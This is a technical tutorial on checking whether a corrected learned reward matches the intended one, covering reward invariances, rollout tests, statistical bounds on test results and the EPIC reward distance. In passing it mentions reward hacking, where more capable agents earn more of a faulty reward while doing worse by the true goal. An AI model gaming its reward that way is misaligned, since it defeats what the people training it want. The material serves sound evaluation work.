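# Checking whether a learned reward is fixed: rollout tests and reward-distance metrics

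## What it means for a learned reward to be fixed

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from people what it should aim at. People give demonstrations, compare pairs of behaviours or correct mistakes. One algorithm uses this information to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the system might take, and another trains the system to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use the method for tasks whose aim they cannot write down as a formula. Such tasks are common. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even for putting a peg in a hole from camera images, the reward usually has to come from data.

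Suppose a kitchen robot has learned in this way to put cups on a shelf. Its teacher notices that it leaves cups at the very edge, corrects it in a dozen cases and refits the reward. The robot now places all twelve cups safely. The new reward may penalise cups near any edge, which is what the teacher meant, or only cups near the edge of this shelf. Or it may reward placing cups in the back left corner, because the teacher happened to guide the cup there each time. All three rewards produce the same twelve placements, but they would lead to different behaviour on another shelf, or with a vase in the back left corner. The placements are therefore rather weak evidence about the reward, though they are good evidence about behaviour in those twelve cases. Anyone who wants better evidence has to decide first what the corrected reward should match, and how closely.

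### States, policies, return and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation, including where the cup and gripper are and how the shelf stands. In each state the robot takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$. The transition dynamics $\tau$ give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a transition, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to every transition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

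One run of the robot is a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the dynamics and sometimes the policy are random, the same policy can give different returns on different runs. $J_R(\pi)$ denotes the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and an optimal policy maximizes this average.

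Let $R$ now be the intended reward, the one that expresses what the people concerned want, and $\hat R$ the corrected reward that came out of the feedback. Let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ be optimal policies for each. The regret is

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

Both terms use the intended reward, so the regret is what people lose, by their own standards, when the robot optimises the corrected reward. It depends on the environment (the dynamics and the starting states), so the same two rewards can have zero regret in one kitchen and high regret in another. It can also depend on which optimal policy the training finds. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so training could find a policy with low regret by chance, but this would not mean the reward was fixed.

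### Why the numbers need not match

The size of the difference between $\hat R$ and $R$ on each transition doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two counterexamples. Multiplying a reward by a thousand creates a huge numerical difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ can be made arbitrarily close by shrinking $\epsilon$, yet they rank all policies in opposite order.

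So some differences between rewards do not matter at all, and a sensible comparison has to ignore them. Positive scaling is the simplest. If

$$R'(s,a,s') = c \cdot R(s,a,s'), \quad c > 0$$

then every return grows by the factor $c$ and the best policy stays the best, in any environment.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and set

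$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added terms can be large, and they can change the reward of every single transition. Along a run, though, they cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The next step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, which the discount turns into $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms disappear. After $T$ steps all that remains is

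$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave note in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that the first of these terms vanishes on an endless run if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, and that the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not influence. Every policy's average return therefore shifts by the same constant.

In a small example, the table where the cups stand has a potential of 0, the middle of the kitchen 5 and the shelf 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that walks from the table to the shelf in two steps receives shaping rewards of 4.5 and then 4, for a discounted total of $4.5 + 0.9 \times 4 = 8.1$. It then stays at the shelf, where each further step gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. These later rewards sum to $-8.1$ after discounting, so the robot's shaping total is zero, the same as for a robot that never leaves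 the table. Someone who looked at only the first two rewards would wrongly conclude that shaping favors walking to the shelf.

Adding a constant to every reward is a case of shaping in which the potential is the same in all states. If runs end, the potential has to be zero in their final states, because a robot that stops after finishing its task never incurs the later penalties that would cancel the earlier shaping rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of shaping.

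The same authors describe a change of another kind, which is harmless in one environment and possibly ruinous in another. It is redistribution over next states. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by redistribution if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s')$$

Here $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Each action has the same average reward under both rewards, though they may split it differently among the possible outcomes. Suppose that carrying a full cup quickly spills it one time in ten, and that the task then ends. The intended reward gives 2 for a clean delivery and −8 for a spill, an average of 1. Carrying the cup slowly never spills it and gives 0.5 under both rewards. A corrected reward that gives 1 for quick carrying, whether or not the cup spills, has the same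 average, so the robot should hurry under either reward. Then someone lays a thick rug, which leaves both rewards unchanged but makes quick carrying spill the cup half the time. Hurrying now averages −3 under the intended reward, so the robot should slow down. It still averages 1 under the corrected reward, so a robot trained on that reward hurries, and the regret is 3.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any target values for the average reward of each action, some redistribution that is invisible under the original dynamics produces exactly those values under the new dynamics, for every state and action at which the two dynamics differ. This is a worst case. If the spill rate moves only from 10 to 11 per cent, the redistributed reward needs extremely large entries to do much harm, and a learning algorithm is unlikely to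 produce them by accident. Transitions that cannot happen in the original environment are a greater worry, because the definition allows them any reward, including wrong values of ordinary size. If the reward takes only the state and action as inputs, and not the next state, the problem does not arise because there is nothing to redistribute.

### How much agreement is enough

A learned reward can be "fixed" in several senses. The weakest, which the teacher in the kitchen has already checked, is that the corrected reward and the intended reward make the same action best in the states somebody inspected.

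A stricter standard demands the same optimal policies throughout one environment, which means the same set of best actions in every state. This is still a loose fit. Skalse and Abate prove that $\hat R$ meets it exactly when some function $\psi$ on states satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(\hat R(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\bigr) \le \psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R$ and for no others. In words: assign any value you like to each state, let the best actions attain it, and let all the other actions fall short by any amount. The corrected reward may put the inferior actions in whatever order it likes. Gleave and colleagues give the standard illustration. A user ranks three outcomes A > B > C, and the agent learns A > C > B. It goes to A, as it should. Block the way to A and it goes to C, the worst of the three.

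The natural repair is to require $R$ and $\hat R$ to order all policies in the environment the same way, so that whenever one policy has a higher average return than another under $R$, it does under $\hat R$ too. Skalse and Abate show that this holds if and only if the two rewards differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. The whole ordering matters in practice, even for a robot that never leaves its kitchen, because training rarely finds a truly optimal policy. A reward that identifies the best policy but misranks the runners-up gives no protection when training settles on a runner-up.

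The ordering standard still applies to only one set of dynamics, and the rug example passes it. The strictest standard here requires agreement on the optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Scaling and shaping meet this standard whatever the dynamics. They also preserve the whole ordering, since they only multiply every average return by one positive number and shift it by one constant. Redistribution fails the standard. According to the 1999 paper, any transformation other than scaling and shaping may lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

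These standards differ in how much of the preference structure has to match and over how many environments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer a reward from watching someone who is still learning to act well. It ranks measures of error only by how much structure has to match. The weakest is the best-response distance, which is the loss under the true reward from choosing the action that looks best under the inferred one. A stronger measure compares two Boltzmann policies, which choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so mistakes about second-best actions also count. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The strongest measures are norm-based and compare the inferred and true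 values number by number.

Their results suggest that the measures at the two ends of the scale differ greatly. If a learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero, the observer can do well on the best-response distance simply by predicting a reward that puts everything on the learner's last action. No algorithm can guarantee anything comparable on the norm-based measures. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. That behaviour is optimal whether only that action is rewarded or all actions are rewarded equally, so the observer can't tell which is true, however long they watch. The teacher who sees twelve well-placed cups is in much the same position. The researchers doubt that finding the best action is of much use in practice, because one may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour when a system optimises it elsewhere.

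A measure for checking a correction should be strict about preferences but ignore differences in reward that don't affect them, so the strong end of that scale is not the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to fix the sum of the values over all actions before their norm-based comparison is meaningful, because their observer's estimate is otherwise determined only up to an added constant. Scaling and shaping raise the same difficulty for rewards in general. The right standard also depends on where the robot will be used. If it will stay at one bench, the learned reward only has to order policies correctly there, but if it will move to another house, the reward has to be correct across environments, or at least across the houses the robot might plausibly encounter.

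### Distances, false passes and false alarms

The mathematical object that fits this need is a pseudometric. It is a function $d$ that takes two rewards and returns a number of at least zero, such that $d(R,R) = 0$, $d(R_1,R_2) = d(R_2,R_1)$ and

$$d(R_1,R_3) \le d(R_1,R_2) + d(R_2,R_3)$$

An ordinary metric requires that only identical rewards be at distance zero. A pseudometric drops this requirement, so a reward and its shaped or rescaled copy can count as the same. EPIC, the distance from Gleave and colleagues, ignores scaling and shaping. The STARC family of distances, from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) in *STARC*, also ignores redistribution, so a STARC distance of zero means that two rewards order policies the same way under one set of dynamics.

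Many such distances also need a coverage distribution, which determines the transitions used to compare the two rewards and the weight each transition gets. If the distribution leaves out every transition that involves a rug, the distance is unlikely to reveal a wrong reward for spilling on rugs.

A check on a correction can give a false pass, reporting the reward as fixed when it is not, or a false alarm, reporting a fault in a reward that would lead to the intended behaviour. Which results count as errors depends on the chosen standard. The agent that learned A > C > B passes correctly if all that matters is where it goes while A is open, but the pass is false if anyone relies on the agent once A is closed. Comparing raw reward values raises a false alarm whenever a correct reward has been rescaled. Gleave and colleagues point out that watching a trained robot can also raise a false alarm,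 when the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it.

The two checks also require different things from people. A reward distance needs no training run, but someone has to supply a second reward function to compare with the corrected one. This can be the intended reward, if a benchmark provides it, or a stand-in. A rollout test trains a policy on the corrected reward and examines what the policy does. It needs no second reward function, but it does need a judge who can tell good behaviour from bad in the robot's runs.

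## Testing the reward by training a policy and watching it

The rollout test is the older of the two checks. Gleave and colleagues trace it to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations, and in 2020 they described it as the usual way to evaluate a learned reward. It suits the teacher in the kitchen, who cares where the cups end up and has no view on what reward each transition should get.

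### The procedure

The tester begins by choosing environments: which kitchens, which shelves, where the cups start, and how often each arrangement comes up. This choice determines which faults the test can reveal. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. A rollout test in which moves always succeeded would find no difference between them. On a slippery grid, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, where it incurs a penalty of 1, because a slip from the middle row could land it in a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

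Next, the tester freezes the corrected reward and trains a policy on it from random starting parameters. A weak training run may stop before the policy reaches the behaviour that earns the most reward, leaving a fault hidden. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of a faulty reward while doing worse by the true one. So the tester should train at least as hard as anyone will train later, because a better algorithm may expose a fault that the test missed.

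The tester then runs the policy from randomly chosen starting states and records what happens. Longer runs catch faults that take longer to appear. For example, a robot may put a cup safely on a table, then knock it off two minutes later while reaching for a plate.

If a benchmark supplies the intended reward, a program can score the runs with it. Otherwise people have to watch the runs and score them. The corrected reward can't be used for this, because training has just pushed the policy toward whatever that reward scores highly. Judges can mark each run as a success or a failure, or give partial credit, which keeps more information. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that a policy that completes 90 per cent of a task is clearly better than one that never moves, yet both have a success rate of zero.

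Finally, the tester should set a pass mark before looking at any runs. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) learned a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged ant that ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant crawled forwards on its hind legs and scored 130 on average, while a policy trained on the true reward in the same damaged body scored 316. The learned reward passes if the ant only has to move forwards, but fails if the ant has to score within ten per cent of what the true reward achieves. A stricter mark reduces false passes but produces more false alarms, so the tester has to know which error would be worse.

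### Why the policy has to be new

Many methods learn a reward and train a policy at the same time, so a trained policy already exists when the feedback ends. Testing the reward by watching that policy is a mistake, even though it would save a training run. An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how large the mistake is.

In their task, PointMaze, a simulated point on a plane has to get round a wall to a goal. They learned a reward for it in four ways, always from data that a program generated with the true reward. One method fitted the reward directly to the true reward values, and another fitted it to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced. AIRL trains a policy to imitate an expert while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's transitions from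 the expert's. The reward comes from this second network, so it keeps changing as the policy improves. One version used a reward that depended only on the state, while the other's also depended on the action.

Gleave and colleagues then froze each reward and trained nine new policies on it, each with a different random seed and for a million steps. They scored every policy with the true reward. All the returns are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

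| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same AIRL rewards lost five to six times as much. This happened even though the researchers had run AIRL five times and kept the best result.

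Their explanation is that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions taken by the policy they were trained with, but not on the different transitions that a new policy takes when it starts from scratch. During joint training, the reward only has to be right near the policy's current behaviour. If the policy moves away from that behaviour, the reward changes and corrects it. A frozen reward can't do this, and a new policy starts with more or less random actions, in states where the reward may never have had to be right.

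The last column comes from a second maze, based on an idea from Fu and colleagues. In Fu and colleagues' version, the way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test, so a policy that has memorised the route runs into the wall. A reward that encodes the goal should still train a policy that reaches it, and Gleave and colleagues' regression and preference rewards did. In Fu and colleagues' own experiments, the state-only AIRL reward also did, and it was the only one they tried that worked consistently. But the state-only AIRL reward that Gleave and colleagues learned failed to train a new policy even in the first maze. The two teams used different policy-training algorithms, which may account for some of this. Whatever the cause, a method's success in one laboratory is weak evidence about the reward it produces in another.

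McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make the problem worse. They learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from synthetic preferences, and varied how much the accompanying policy was trained between rounds of feedback. For each setting they learned the reward ten times and trained five new policies on each result. With more training, the accompanying policy improved but the new policies got worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. They hypothesize that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so there is little data on the bad and middling behaviour a new policy goes through as it learns. They didn't see a similar significant effect in a small environment with finitely many states.

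That small environment did show another kind of failure. It has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies, trained alongside the learned reward, rarely went outside that room, so the learned reward had little data on outside states and sometimes assigned them high values for no reason. Some new policies got almost no true reward, while others did much better than the original ones. When the researchers averaged five reward networks instead of using one, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

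Correcting a reward through rounds of feedback can also leave the final version untested. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repair a faulty reward in a loop. They train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, fit a correction to those preferences, and repeat. The loop ends right after the last correction, so the latest policy was trained on the previous reward and no policy has yet been trained on the final one.

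### When a good reward fails

If the retrained policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in the training rather than in the reward. Suppose the corrected reward gives 1 when a cup stands safely on a shelf and 0 otherwise. That may be exactly what the teacher wants, but an arm that moves at random will almost never put a cup on a shelf, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Adding suitable potential shaping could make training much faster. The original reward might then fail a rollout test that the shaped one passes, even though the two are equivalent.

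The PointMaze results contain a mild case of this. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference reward averaged −5.04 and policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59, and the 95 per cent intervals don't overlap. No policy can score higher on the true reward than the optimal policy for that reward, so training on the true reward must have failed to find the optimal policy. A tester who required an average of at least −5.5 in that maze would have rejected the true reward.

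If the tester has a reward known to be correct, they can train on it as a control, using the same algorithm and environment. Gleave and colleagues did this with the true reward, and their new policies solved the maze, so the algorithm was capable of solving it. The failures with the AIRL rewards are therefore more likely due to the rewards themselves, although one correct reward can be harder to learn from than another. The distances between these rewards and the true one, which the next section explains, support the same conclusion.

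Outside a benchmark there is usually no such reward, but there may be a policy that people already trust, such as the one behind a set of good demonstrations. The tester can compute its return under the corrected reward $\hat R$ and compare it with that of the new policy. Suppose the new policy behaves badly and

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{trusted}}) > J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{new}})$$

If the corrected reward ranks a good policy above the new, badly behaved one, the new policy isn't optimal even for that reward. Training fell short, so the bad behaviour is not evidence for or against the reward. If the corrected reward instead ranks the bad policy above the good one, the reward is at fault, even if longer training would have produced a better policy.

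### When a bad reward passes

False passes are harder to catch because the agent's behavior looks correct. The earlier agent, for example, learned A > C > B from a user who wanted A > B > C. As long as A is available, its regret is zero in every run, so the tester can't discover that it ranks B and C wrongly, however many runs they watch.

More runs help only if the test environments sometimes block A. If one kitchen in 200 blocks A, a test in 300 random kitchens has a 22 per cent chance of including none that do. A tester who thinks of blocking A needs only one run. This is a strong argument for designing some environments by hand instead of drawing them all at random, though designing by hand only covers the changes that somebody thinks of.

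A bad reward can pass a rollout test even in a changed environment. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward to the true reward values on an expert's transitions in a small gridworld. The fitted reward closely matched the true one on those transitions, but it had apparently learned a different rule. When they added a second goal block, the fitted reward's outputs became badly distorted, but a policy trained on it still did well. They write that learned rewards "can sometimes get lucky". They also describe a case where the learned reward would have encouraged an agent to seek out an object that destroys the goal.

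### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the policy passes every run. How often might it still fail? Let $p$ be its true failure rate over the chosen distribution of environments, and let the tester draw $n$ environments independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5 per cent:

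$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is just under 1 per cent. With twelve, it is 22 per cent, and even that is too optimistic for the twelve cups in the kitchen, because the teacher picked those cases and then corrected the reward on them. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. To get back to 1 per cent, the tester needs about 475 runs in total with no second failure.

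Published figures can differ slightly from those given by the formula above. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula gives an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8 per cent. The difference arises because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and the 3 with about 3.7.

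The formula requires independent runs, which are hard to get with robots. The same survey warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs without a break. If one person resets the cups in the same way 300 times in a row, those trials provide less information than 300 independent ones would.

More seriously, the bound holds only for the distribution from which the test environments were drawn. Suppose the robot always spills on thick rugs, and 5 per cent of the homes where it will work have them, but no test kitchen did. Its failure rate in those homes overall will be at least 5 per cent, even if all 300 test runs were clean.

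The bound also applies to a single policy, but the tester wants to know about the reward. Training on the same reward with another random seed produces a different policy, so each training run counts as only one trial of the reward. Gleave and colleagues used nine runs for each reward. If nine runs all turn out well, the same formula still gives an upper bound of 28 per cent on the chance of a bad run.

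### Comparing two policies on a real robot

In practice, testers often want to know whether the correction improved anything, so they compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the old reward. Both sets of results are noisy. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the new one 80 per cent. By the standard calculation, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate needs about 80 runs of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

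Matched pairs reduce the number of trials needed. The tester runs both policies from the same starting arrangement and compares them only on the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't favour either policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, says that 57 pairs are needed for a twenty-point difference in success rate.

Robot laboratories seldom run this many trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 as the usual range, because people have to reset the scene after each trial and large policies compute their actions slowly. The survey on robot hands quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Snyder and colleagues point out that adding trials whenever the result is unclear invalidates an ordinary statistical test,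 because each new check is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance.

Sequential tests allow repeated checking. The one in *Beyond Binary Success* keeps a running total of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores between 0 and 1, the tester updates it:

$$X \leftarrow X \cdot \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair changes $X$, and the tester may adjust it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The tester can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20 and declare the new policy better at the 5 per cent level. If $\xi = 0.5$ and the new policy leads by 0.4 in every pair, each pair multiplies $X$ by 1.2 and the test ends after 17 pairs.

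Finer scores help a lot with such a test. On five hardware tasks, with at most 50 trials per policy, the best pass/fail method reached a decision in two, after 15 and 23 trials. Partial credit with six to eight levels led to a decision in four, after 12 to 36 trials. Neither method reached a decision on the fifth. But a partial-credit rubric is a small hand-written reward, and if it gives no credit for avoiding the vase, the scores won't show that only one policy avoids it. The new policy can also beat the old one without being good enough.

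### Using stored runs instead

A tester may hope to avoid new runs altogether. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of a new policy $\pi$ from stored runs that some other policy $b$ produced. Its simplest form, importance sampling, gives more weight to the stored runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

$$\hat J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

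Here $G_i$ is the return of stored run $i$ under the intended reward, and the product compares how likely the two policies were to take the actions in that run. The transition dynamics cancel, so the estimate doesn't require knowing them. The estimate is right on average as long as $b$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take.

In practice the estimate can vary wildly. Suppose each run consists of ten choices between two actions, the old policy chose at random, and the new policy always makes one particular choice. On average, only one stored run in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. That run gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so only about ten of 10,000 stored runs are useful. Fitting a model of the returns can make the estimate more stable, but the result then depends on the model's predictions wherever data are thin.

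Off-policy evaluation is especially difficult for a corrected reward, because the correction is supposed to change the robot's behaviour and the old runs may contain little of the new behaviour. Someone also has to score the stored runs by the intended standard. If the returns $G_i$ come from the corrected reward, the estimate only measures how well the policy does by the reward being tested. The stored runs also come from the old kitchens, so they can't show what happens when the wall moves or a rug appears. The method is most useful for rejecting a clearly bad policy before it moves a real arm.

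### Computing time, robot time and danger

In simulation, training is the slowest part of the test. Gleave and colleagues needed a little over 16 minutes on a workstation to train one policy for a very simple control task, moving a point along a line. Training on five rewards with three seeds each took just over four hours. Training time multiplies in a full test, because each new reward, environment and seed may need its own run, and correcting the reward again means starting over.

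On a real arm, the same million steps would take 14 hours without a pause at 20 steps a second, and nine seeds would take 125 hours. Testing takes less time, about ten hours for 300 runs of two minutes each, including the reset. A tester would therefore normally train in simulation and keep the robot for the final runs. However, Snyder and colleagues call simulation an imperfect proxy, and a mismatch between the simulation and the real arm can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

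Rollout tests can also be dangerous, because they require training a policy to get as much of the corrected reward as possible and running it before anyone knows whether that reward is safe to optimize. If the policy fails one time in a hundred, 300 runs will produce about three failures. That is tolerable if a failure means a broken cup, but not if the robot lifts patients and a failure could injure one.

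Testers can start in simulation, limit the arm's speed and force, use plastic cups and keep a hand on the stop button. But these precautions change the environment. An arm that moves slowly may never spill, so a slow test reveals little about spilling at full speed. And if a supervisor stops the arm just before it hits the vase, that failure goes unrecorded unless the tester counts the stop as a failure.

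## Computing the EPIC distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare two rewards without training a policy on either. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential shaping, then measures how closely the converted rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls EPIC the pioneering work on reward distances, and several papers from 2026 still report it.

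The tester needs the discount factor $\gamma$ and two reward functions that a program can query on any transition. They also choose distributions $\mathcal{D}_S$ over states and $\mathcal{D}_A$ over actions for rewriting the rewards, and a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over transitions for comparing them. The formulas don't use the transition dynamics or the starting states, though the tester may run the robot or a simulator to collect transitions.

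### Removing the shaping

The standard form of a reward $R$ is its canonically shaped version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters are random draws: $S$ and $S'$ come independently from $\mathcal{D}_S$, and $A$ comes from $\mathcal{D}_A$. A shorthand makes the formula easier to read. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are both random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(s)$ over all states. Then

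$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward. The $-\Phi(s)$ part is the same for every transition out of $s$, so it also appears in $m(s)$, and subtracting $m(s)$ cancels it. Likewise, $m(s')$ contains $-\Phi(s')$, so adding $\gamma\, m(s')$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ part. This leaves a constant that depends on the average potential, which the term $-\gamma\,\bar m$ cancels. That term also cancels what remains of any constant added to all the rewards.

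The terms $\gamma\, m(s') - m(s)$ have the form of potential shaping, with $m$ as the potential. The canonical reward is therefore a shaped version of the original and has the same optimal policies.

In a small example there are two states, $x$ and $y$, and one action. The discount is 0.9, the state distribution is uniform, and the reward $R$ is 1 for arriving at $y$ and 0 for arriving at $x$. From either state, a random next state is $y$ half the time, so $m(x) = m(y) = \bar m = 0.5$. The canonical reward for arriving at $y$ is

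$$1 + 0.45 - 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.5$$

and for arriving at $x$ it is −0.5.

Now shape $R$ with a potential of 0 at $x$ and 1 at $y$, and call the result $R'$. Going from $x$ to $y$ earns $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and going back costs 1. The averages are now $m(x) = 0.95$, $m(y) = -0.05$ and $\bar m = 0.45$. For the move from $x$ to $y$, the formula gives

$$1.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.05) - 0.95 - 0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.5$$

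The other three transitions also come out the same as before.

| Transition | $R$ | $R'$ (shaped) | $C(R)$ | $C(R')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to x$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x \to y$ | 1 | 1.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| $y \to x$ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $y \to y$ | 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

### From canonical rewards to a distance

The second stage draws transitions from the coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. Pearson correlation is the usual measure of how well a straight line relates two quantities. It doesn't change if someone multiplies either quantity by a positive number or adds a constant, so differences of scale disappear here. The distance is

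$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 when the canonical rewards agree up to scale, 1 when they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. A reported distance $D$ is easier to interpret as a correlation, $\rho = 1 - 2D^2$. Distances of 0.1, 0.27 and 0.5 correspond to correlations of 0.98, about 0.85 and 0.5. A reward at distance 0.71 has no linear relation to the intended one, so $1 - D$ (here 0.29) does not measure how much of the reward is right.

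In the two-state example, the raw values of $R$ and $R'$ over the four transitions have a correlation of 0.88, so a tester who skips canonicalisation gets a distance of 0.24. If the potential at $y$ is −10 instead of 1, the raw distance rises to 0.90, and the two rewards look almost like opposites. With canonicalisation, the distance is zero in both cases.

The distance also equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards, once each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared distance is an average over transitions, so a tester can list the transitions that contribute most to it and look for a pattern, such as all of them involving a rug.

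One wrong reward value can spread to other transitions, however, because it enters the averages. Gleave and colleagues work out how far. If the reward for going from $x$ to $x'$ by action $u$ is off by $\lambda$, the adjustment that canonicalisation makes to any reward changes by at most

$$\lambda\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\,\mathcal{D}_S(x)\bigr)\,\mathcal{D}_A(u)\,\mathcal{D}_S(x')$$

With nine states, five actions, uniform distributions and a discount of 0.99, this is about 2.5 per cent of the error, compared with 72.5 per cent in the two-state example. Spreading the distributions over many states and actions therefore makes the canonical form less sensitive to any single value.

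### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small grid, a program can compute all these averages exactly. A robot arm has far too many states for that, so the tester estimates them:

1. Draw a batch of $N_V$ transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of $N_M$ pairs, each consisting of a state $x$ and an action $u$, from $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$.
3. For each transition $(s,a,s')$ in the first batch, average $R(s',u,x)$ and $R(s,u,x)$ over the second batch. These averages estimate $m(s')$ and $m(s)$.
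4. Compute $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s)$ for both rewards. The constant $\gamma\,\bar m$ can be left out because the correlation ignores it.
5. Correlate the two lists of results and convert the correlation into a distance.

Repeating this with fresh samples shows how much the estimate varies. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 draws in each batch and 30 random seeds.

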